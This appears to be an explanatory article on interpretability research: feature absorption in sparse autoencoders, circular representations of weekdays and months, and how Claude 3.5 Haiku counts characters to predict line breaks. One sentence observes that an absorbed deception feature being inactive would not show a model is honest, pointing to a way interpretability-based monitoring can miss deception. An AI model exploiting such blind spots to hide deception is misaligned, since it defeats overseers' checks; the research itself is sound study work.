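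The "short" feature's dictionary vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's cosine. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the S feature normally was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. Removing only the part of its vector that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore replaced the main S feature as the source of later layers' information that the word starts with S.

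To see what the SAE gains, let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". The activation for "snake" is p, and the activation for "short" is p + c.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reading vector of the S feature | p | p − c |
| Dictionary vector of the S feature | p | p |
| Reading vector of the "short" feature | c | c |
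| Dictionary vector of the "short" feature | c | p + c |
| Strengths on "snake" (S, "short") | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short" (S, "short") | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | p + c | p + c |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly. On "short", the S feature's reading under absorption is (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off, and the total strength falls from 2 to 1. If 5% of activations contain both concepts and another 20% contain only the first, the average total falls from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25.

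This calculation, from Chanin and colleagues' proof, ignores the usual rule that dictionary vectors have length 1. The vector p + c has length 1.41, so under that rule the "short" feature would need a strength of 1.41. The average would then be 0.27, still a saving. Absorption saves a TopK SAE one of its k active features, and Chanin and colleagues found it in SAEs of that type too.

They also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature appeared only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature. If the general feature's true strength varied, absorption was only partial. In one example, the SAE gave the general feature a strength of 0.22 instead of the correct 1. If the specific feature appeared alone in 5% of cases, the general feature's strength fell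 to 0.67.

To measure the rate of absorption, Chanin and colleagues divided the number of clear cases by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. In a clear case, every main feature for the letter was inactive, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rates were higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs that allowed fewer features to be active at once. They are probably underestimates, because the definition misses partial absorption and absorption by several features at once.

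Splitting a feature for the letter L into one for "l" and one for "L" would be fairly harmless, because an observer can see both parts. Absorption is harder to notice, because the exceptions don't appear among the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. If a deception feature behaved this way, its being inactive would not show that the model was being honest. However, first letters are an unusually clean test, and the rates may differ for categories such as animals.

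### Changing the SAE

Matryoshka SAEs remove part of the reason for absorption. During training, a small group of features must reconstruct each activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest group contains the S feature but not the "short" feature. If the S feature is inactive on "short", that group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is |p + c|² = 2. If the S feature is active, the error is only 1. Leaving the feature inactive slightly lowers the sparsity penalty, but the extra error normally outweighs that reduction. Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on Gemma-2-2B in 2025 and reported less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction.

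However, the protection works only if the general feature belongs to a smaller group than the specific one. Small groups also introduce their own error. With the frequencies above, the single direction that best rebuilds both p and p + c is tilted 13 degrees from p towards c, because the tilt recovers a little of "short" as well. The general feature is then active where it should be, but its vector is also tilted slightly towards its most common children.

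Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, that ordinary SAEs have trouble extracting correlated features because they implicitly assume features are nearly perpendicular. Their encoder picks the dictionary vector that best matches the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and then repeats the search on what is left.

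Consider a dictionary that contains the unit vectors for animal and mammal from the earlier example. For the activation (1, 1, 1), which represents text about animals in general, a single round of dot products gives 1.73 for animal and a false reading of 1 for mammal. Matching pursuit picks animal and subtracts it, which leaves nothing, so the mammal feature correctly stays inactive. But for the activation (3, 0, 0), it picks mammal first, which also leaves nothing, so animal never activates. Matching pursuit can therefore distinguish overlapping features and still leave the general one inactive, if the dictionary contains a vector that represents both the general and the specific concept.

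Chanin and colleagues are most hopeful about meta-SAEs, which train a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. In earlier work, a meta-SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The same procedure might recover the S direction hidden in the "short" feature.

### A lattice of concepts

Another approach is to take the dictionary as it is and work out which concepts it can still distinguish. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. For any concept, they find the features that are active on all its inputs, then collect every input that activates all those features. If the result is the original set, the features together pick out the concept, but if it is larger,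 the dictionary merges the concept with the extra inputs. The sets this procedure leaves unchanged form a lattice, in which each set lies below the larger sets that contain it.

In the spelling example, the procedure shows how absorption changes a hierarchy. When the features are separate, all words that start with S activate the S feature, and no other words do, so "starts with S" has its own place in the lattice. The word "short" activates both the S feature and the "short" feature, so it lies below "starts with S". With absorption, no feature is active on all the S words. Because the list of features they share is empty, every input satisfies it, and "starts with S" merges with the whole dataset. The word "short" keeps its own place but no longer lies below a set of S words.

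Zhang and colleagues also prove when ReLU features could, in principle, isolate a concept. Each feature has a flat boundary, so the region where several features are all active has no dents or holes. For a finite set of activations, such a combination of features can isolate a concept only if no activation outside the concept is a weighted average of activations inside it. A child category that surrounds some of its siblings in activation space fails this condition, however many features the SAE has. Categories clustered tightly at the corners of a simplex satisfy it.

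Combining features also increases the number of concepts a dictionary can describe. A hundred features can describe at most 100 concepts if each concept gets its own feature, but allowing pairs too raises the limit to 5,050. These results concern which features could exist, and training may not find them. In the spelling example, a dictionary with separate features exists and rebuilds every activation perfectly, but the dictionary with absorption has a lower sparsity penalty.

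## Days of the week: a concept on a circle

Language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which places every day next to both of its neighbours. On a line, the first and last days would be far apart. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported this circular arrangement in 2024, and much of the later work on curved representations built on this finding.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

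In that paper, Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension, without choosing the concepts in advance. An SAE tends to cover a circle with several features whose dictionary vectors point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and used PCA to look at the shape of the result.

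In both GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B, one group of features placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

Two directions in the same plane may represent two unrelated concepts. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as dog breeds might be. A circle doesn't split into independent parts, because when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other has to be zero. The researchers ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard they were to split, and weekdays came 9th and months 28th. However, they found few other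 interpretable groups, and they do not know whether such concepts are rare or their method misses them.

### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would get, so a model can have a circle of weekdays without being able to do arithmetic with it.

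In Mistral and Llama, the researchers changed the activation at the day's own token. They trained a probe to find a plane in which the days lay on a circle, and moved the activation to another day's position in that plane. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

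The plane from the SAE features worked nearly as well as the probe's. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer ahead of the original by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. When the researchers applied both layer 8 planes to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the probe's plane had almost no effect. This suggests that an SAE trained on general text may find a more robust plane than a probe fitted to one set of questions.

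The researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined which day Mistral gave. These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the starting day from this plane, but they don't show how the model then adds two days. The model could rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, or it could use the plane only to identify the day and do the addition some other way.

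### Why text produces a circle

A circle can arise from the statistics of text, whether or not it is useful for arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, using word embeddings, which reflect how often words occur near each other. They assume that for words such as months, this frequency, compared with chance, depends only on how far apart the words are in the cycle, so January and February are as closely associated as June and July.

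The days of the week are a simple example of the same assumption. Suppose that each day has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. These similarities form a matrix with one row per day, and each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The embeddings come from the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvector is a list of seven numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue.

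Number the days d from 0 to 6, and let φ be a seventh of a turn, about 51°. The pattern cos(kφd) then goes through k cycles per week. The matrix replaces each day's number with a weighted sum over all seven days, to which the two days at distance j contribute their weight times

cos(kφ(d + j)) + cos(kφ(d − j)) = 2 cos(kφj) · cos(kφd)

The right-hand side is the original pattern times a constant. The same is true for every distance, so the whole sum is also a multiple of the original pattern. The cosine pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine pattern, with the same eigenvalue:

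λₖ = 1 + 2(0.5 cos kφ + 0.2 cos 2kφ + 0.1 cos 3kφ)

In the embeddings, each pattern becomes a coordinate, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. A cosine and a sine with equal scales trace a circle. There is also a constant pattern, but it doesn't distinguish the days because it gives them all the same value.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue of the pair | Share of the variation between days | Share of the squared distance between neighbouring days |
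|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 62% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 14% | 33% |

The pair with one cycle per week has the largest eigenvalue, so PCA shows it first, as a circle with the days in order. The other two pairs also form circles, but with the days in a different order. In the second, Monday sits between Friday and Thursday. These smaller circles account for most of the squared distance between neighbouring days, as the last column shows. A researcher who keeps only the two largest components loses 71% of the squared distance between Monday and Tuesday. This fits Olah's suggestion that a network may add extra bends to a curve to keep neighbouring values apart.

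Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. They then removed all information about which months occur together, and the embeddings still put the months in a circle. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) Other words can supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. Adding a few strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

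The proofs apply only to word embeddings. A language model can also adjust its activations to the context, and when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. The circle of months is a special case of the extended theory, which also explains a sphere on which language models represent objects in the night sky.

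### Steering from Tuesday to Friday

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the shape of the circle matters for a model's answers. They used the same method as in their experiment on ages, again in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. This time they asked questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and fitted a closed curve through the seven centroids at the last token.

The second curve, for the output probabilities, covered the seven days and one more category for all other tokens. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q by

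√(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose that the model gives the correct day a probability of 0.8 and each of its neighbours 0.1. The distance between the outputs for Monday and Tuesday is then 0.66. It is 0.95 for Monday and Wednesday, and 1 for Monday and Thursday. The small probabilities given to neighbouring days are therefore enough to arrange the outputs in a loop as well.

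Distance along the activation curve correlated with distance along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distance between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 and 0.53. As with ages, some of this gap is expected. But if the centroids were evenly spaced on a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate with distances around the circle at 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months. The real curves must therefore be uneven or bend out of the plane, especially the one for months.

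For every pair of days, the researchers then moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day.

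The geometry of a circle explains part of this. Tuesday and Friday are three sevenths of a turn apart, or 154°, so the midpoint of the straight line between them lies at

cos(154°/2) = 0.22

of the radius from the centre. The signal that distinguishes the days has lost more than three quarters of its strength there, which gives unrelated tokens a chance to win. For neighbouring days, the midpoint lies at 0.90 of the radius, so the straight path hardly leaves the circle.

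A weak signal does not explain the jumps, because the midpoint still points towards the gap between Wednesday and Thursday. The smaller circles from the co-occurrence example suggest a reason. When the embeddings keep all the patterns, the dot product of two days' vectors equals their similarity. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday therefore has a dot product of ½(1 + 0.1) = 0.55 with each of those days, but only ½(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 with Wednesday and Thursday. If later layers score each day roughly by this dot product, the answer will jump from Tuesday to Friday, skipping Wednesday and Thursday.

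Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the outputs strayed from the output curve along each path. For this they used a distance that is 0 for identical probabilities and has no upper limit. They then reversed the experiment by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the activation curve. The R² values in the table measure how closely the resulting path, or a straight path, followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

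| Concept | Straying of outputs, curved path | Straying of outputs, straight path | R², path found from outputs | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse experiment is the stronger evidence, because a search that used only the outputs moved towards the curve fitted to the activations. But the match was far from perfect, especially for ages.

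The method also worked for a structure that the model could only have learned from the prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk over the grid, written as a list of 2,048 nouns. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed only the model's apparent row in the grid, and moving in the other direction changed only its apparent column.

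Manifold steering, as the paper calls this method, requires a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers knew the correct answer to every question and used it to compute the centroids. They also chose concepts whose structure was known and whose values were the answers to the questions. They acknowledge that the method has not been tested on concepts such as sycophancy or refusal, where nobody knows what shape to expect and the effect may only appear over many tokens. In Llama, they intervened only in layer 28 of 32, when most of the computation is over. The results therefore show how late layers turn a position on the circle into an answer, but not how the model arrived at that position.

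### Adding days in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied that earlier computation in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared questions about weekdays, months and times on a 24-hour clock with ordinary addition. They found that Llama works out "six months after August" by adding 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate halfway around a circle of months.

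The researchers first located the step where the model combines the two parts of the question. For each part, they trained a method to find a small subspace, with at most eight dimensions for weekdays and months, where patching would change the answer correctly. For example, patching October into "two months after April" as the starting month should give December. Patches at the last token worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patches of the answer began to work. Ordinary addition followed a similar pattern in the same layer.

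The researchers then found a circle at the token for the starting day or month in many successive layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the model had combined the inputs by layer 18.

Patching between different kinds of question showed that the activation contained the ordinary sum instead. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of output, this patch gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, and it never made the model output a month.

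This patch also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, the third month, but after patching they produced different numbers. A circle of twelve months could not separate them, because 3 and 15 fall at the same point on it. The patch often produced the right sum even when the model answered a month question incorrectly. For questions like "twenty months after October", it produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to occur when it converts the sum into a month.

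The model does use circles for this addition, but the circles represent numbers rather than calendar positions. Their periods include 2, 5 and 10, and two numbers share a position on a circle if they differ by a multiple of its period. On the circle with period 10, 14 shares a position with 4 and is 72° from 2, whereas on a calendar circle with period 12 it would share a position with 2. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the number circles using only addition problems, then used those probes to steer the model's answers to questions about weekdays, months and hours. They had to amplify the signal to ten times its usual size, so later layers may also use something other than these circles.

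The researchers traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Without these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When the researchers removed all the layer's other neurons instead, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, each of which calculates the sum for one period. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only those two made the model more likely to choose a month next to the correct one.

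These findings are compatible with both earlier sets of experiments. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day before the addition, and Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer after it, so both could have found a circle that affects the output even if the model does not rotate it to do the arithmetic. The base-10 result comes from one model and only from questions that add forwards, so the model might use another method for questions such as "four months before July". Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 into February.

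### Between one day and the next

A curve fitted through seven centroids also passes through points between the days. Engels and colleagues saw some evidence that these points are meaningful. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" was slightly closer to Monday on the circle, and "very late on Tuesday" was slightly closer to Wednesday. The circle might therefore represent time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the circle represents seven separate states. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a curve through the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation around it at a constant speed, but they did this in layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. When they steered in layer 28, the output changed much more smoothly. They conclude that smooth changes from steering near the output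 don't show that the model represents anything between the days, because late activations translate almost directly into word scores.

The researchers also measured how strongly a small change at each point in layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the centre like spokes. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that real inputs produce, so the pattern suggests that the model rarely encounters the points between the days. Part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those tokens. They caution that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

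Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps. They first varied the time of day, using sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday." Early and late times moved the activation towards the neighbouring days, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

In a causal test with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the circle of weekdays.

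The researchers also tested whether points between two days represent uncertainty about which day is meant. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured each day. As a sentence became less certain, its activation moved towards the centre along the spoke of one of the two days, rather than around the circle towards the other. The average of many such activations could still land between the spokes, so a centroid can hide separate clusters.

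Finally, Gupta and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, filling much of the space between the days. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter shrank from 0.65 of the circle's radius to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole circle rather than moving individual days around it.

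This is strong evidence against reading the weekday circle as continuous, like a clock face. But weekdays are also the kind of concept most likely to be represented as separate states, because there are only seven and text rarely refers to anything in between. The researchers point out that continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a concept with continuous values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread the same, the activations formed a smooth curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 moved the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out.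 The spread was largely preserved when they moved the mean by steering along the curve.

However, a wide spread can also occur naturally. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own predictions became more spread out for a while and took about 300 more numbers to settle. The curve describes what the model represents once it has seen enough numbers from one distribution, and ordinary changes in the prompt can move the activations off the curve.

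## Counting characters in a line: features and a curve together

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a language model trained on such text learns to predict where each line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. They described the same computation both as interactions between dictionary features and as operations on curves, so the two descriptions can be compared.

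### What the model has to work out

A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no character counts and no marker for the right-hand edge of the page. In the paper's main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". It has 42 characters, leaving room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the correct prediction is a newline token. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

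The model therefore has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted the line breaks with high probability.

### Adding up token lengths

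Haiku's initial activations already contain the length of each token. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to compute the number of characters since the last newline. Each of these heads attends only to that newline for the first s tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens.

A token averages about four characters. While a head attends only to the newline, its output represents about 4s characters. Once its attention has left the newline completely, the line must be at least s + r tokens long, and the output represents about 4(s + r) characters. For a head with s = 4 and r = 8, these estimates are 16 and 48. The head also corrects its estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

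One head gives only a crude estimate of the count, and in the first layer its output varies almost along a straight line. But the heads have different values of s and r, and their outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predicted the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. An archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) adds that attention heads affect the count four times as much as the layers of neurons do.

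### A curve that passes for a line

After these two layers, a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, a result consistent with the count lying along either a line or a helix. Position along the axis of a helix increases steadily, so a probe that points along the axis can predict the count regardless of the turns.

To see the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between them. The averages formed a curve like a helix in the first three dimensions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

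Two experiments showed that the model uses this subspace. In the first, removing it from one early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. In the second, the researchers changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example. At the last two tokens in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

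### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. The model has to distinguish 41 from 42, so neighbouring points must be far enough apart to stand out from noise. With equal steps from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size, which removes differences in length. After rescaling, even an infinitely long straight line covers at most half a circle, or an average of about 1.2° per count. At the other extreme, giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions.

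Haiku's six-dimensional curve is a compromise, and its ripples come from fitting many distinguishable points into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with points on a circle, which has no ends to complicate the calculation. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Like the similarities between weekdays, this arrangement is a sum of wave patterns, and the best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant, a circle that turns once and a circle that turns twice. If these have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

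(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

On the rippled circle, the similarity between two points falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at 104°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. Points on opposite sides of the circle are therefore more alike than points a third of a turn apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing, and found it in Haiku's average activations, in the probes and in the dictionary vectors. In exchange, nearby points are easier to distinguish. If 150 counts fill the circle, two counts that differ by 10 are 24° apart, and their similarity is 0.83 on the rippled circle, compared with 0.91 on a plain one.

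A simulation that involved no language also produced a rippled curve. It used 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with forces that pulled each point towards its six nearest neighbours on either side and pushed it away from all the others. Haiku's real curve is only approximately a sum of waves, partly because larger counts are spaced less finely.

### Rotating one curve onto another

Haiku stores the line width on a second curve, at the newline tokens. An attention head detects whether the edge is near by comparing this width with the current count. It takes the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from the newline, and its weights can first rotate one curve relative to the other.

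A plain circle shows how this works. Let each character correspond to 2.4°, so that 150 characters make a full turn, and suppose that a head rotates the current count forward by five characters. For a count i and a width k, the dot product is then

cos(2.4° × (k − i − 5))

This product is largest when five characters remain, whether the width is 50 or 120. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, their product would grow with both instead of peaking near the line's edge.

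Gurnee and colleagues found heads of this kind, which they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probes for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and each count probe was most similar to the probe for the equal width. After one boundary head's weights transformed the probes, the maximum similarity rose to almost 1, and each count probe was most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

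One boundary head cannot determine how many characters remain, because a cosine falls off equally on both sides of its peak. The head in the circle example responds the same to 0 and 10 remaining characters, and one of Haiku's boundary heads could not distinguish 5 from 17. Haiku therefore combines about three heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there would be others, because a single head could not have produced a curve like this. Changing the activation within these two dimensions changed Haiku's prediction of a newline.

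The team also used what it had learned about the heads to disrupt the model's prediction. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in git diffs (records of changes to code). Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the line length, drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. The team tested 180 two-character sequences, and most had a moderate effect. The few that were very disruptive were mostly code symbols. Sequences that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the newline tended to reduce the predicted newline's probability more.

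### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the network, the remaining space in the line and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the model should break the line from those where it shouldn't. Suppose the first number in an activation is the remaining space and the second is the length of the next token, including the space before the word. With eight characters left, the activation is (8, 9) for "aluminum" and (8, 4) for "tin". The dot product with (1, −1) is −1 for "aluminum" and 4 for "tin", and the model should break the line when the result is negative. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum, and the model couldn't distinguish a nine-character token with eight characters left from an eight-character token with nine left.

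Gurnee and colleagues derived a flat boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. Its AUROC for separating places with a line break from places without one was 0.91. Some errors come from the model's incorrect predictions of the next word. The researchers expect words made of several tokens to need some further mechanism.

### Ten features or one curve

The dictionary in this study has 10 million features and comes from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can use activations from several layers. Ten of its features track the character count, with one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Features for larger counts cover wider ranges. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone produced averages that followed the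 original curve closely, with slight kinks near the dictionary vectors.

The features resemble place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular area. Bhalla and colleagues explain that the combination of active cells encodes the animal's location. Haiku's features for the distance to the edge resemble boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. Overlapping features also cover curves for other concepts, a pattern called tiling.

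| Step | Described with features | Described with geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters | Ten features, each active over a range of counts | Position on a curve in six dimensions |
| Compare with the width | Interactions between all the count and width features | Rotation of one curve onto another |
| Estimate the remaining space | Features for different distances from the edge | Position on a curve in two dimensions |
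| Decide whether to break | Features that favour or suppress a newline | A flat boundary |

Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction error, but the feature description is more complicated. If the width also had ten features, describing one boundary head would take 100 numbers, one for each pair of a count feature and a width feature, and describing three heads would take 300. Each head matches counts to widths at a fixed offset, so the numbers follow a simple pattern, but the pattern isn't obvious from a list of pairs. They call the extra effort of understanding such a list a "complexity tax".

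But the researchers could not have started with the curves. They first tried probes and patching, and made little progress. They had not thought to separate the line width from the current count, did not expect the model to store the width only at newlines, and trained probes that assumed a straight-line representation. They made progress after drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence each other and the output. In the "aluminum" example, the graph linked features for the current count and the previous line's width to features for the approaching edge. Those edge features and a feature for saying "aluminum" then fed into a feature for the next word being too long to fit.

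Even then, the features were hard to understand. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the texts that activated them did not show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted how strongly each one activated on text with known character counts. Knowing what to measure also let the researchers fit the curves. The paper describes this success as a proof that such structure exists rather than a general method for finding it, and calls for methods that find curves automatically.

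The ten features may be less arbitrary than features on a circle. Michaud and colleagues had suggested that larger dictionaries might keep dividing a curve more finely, but in Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the features, whereas a circle has no natural starting point. Some splitting still occurred, with three features covering counts of about 20 to 45. One was active for all line widths, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the edge.

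### The same curve in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers looked for the mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on web text wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often the models' top prediction was a newline where a line should break, and how well a linear probe could read the character count at the best layer.

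| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe | Variance in first three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across sizes | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |

Model size alone does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 scored 20%, far below the smaller Pythia-410M, and T-Tech suspects that GPT-2 saw less text of this kind in training. Gemma-3 predicts newlines well even though a linear probe recovers its character count poorly, so such a probe can underestimate what a model can do.

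Unlike Haiku's curve, the curve in these models is clearest in later layers, never in the first two. Three dimensions capture nearly all of its variance, while Haiku's needed six. The dictionary features were similar to Haiku's. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, T-Tech found features that were strongest at particular counts, such as 62 or 69 characters. The peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line.

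The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but did not describe their role in counting. Words that appear 62 characters into a line may have nothing else in common, so it is hard to tell from example texts what the feature tracks. T-Tech had to plot each feature's strength against the character count instead.

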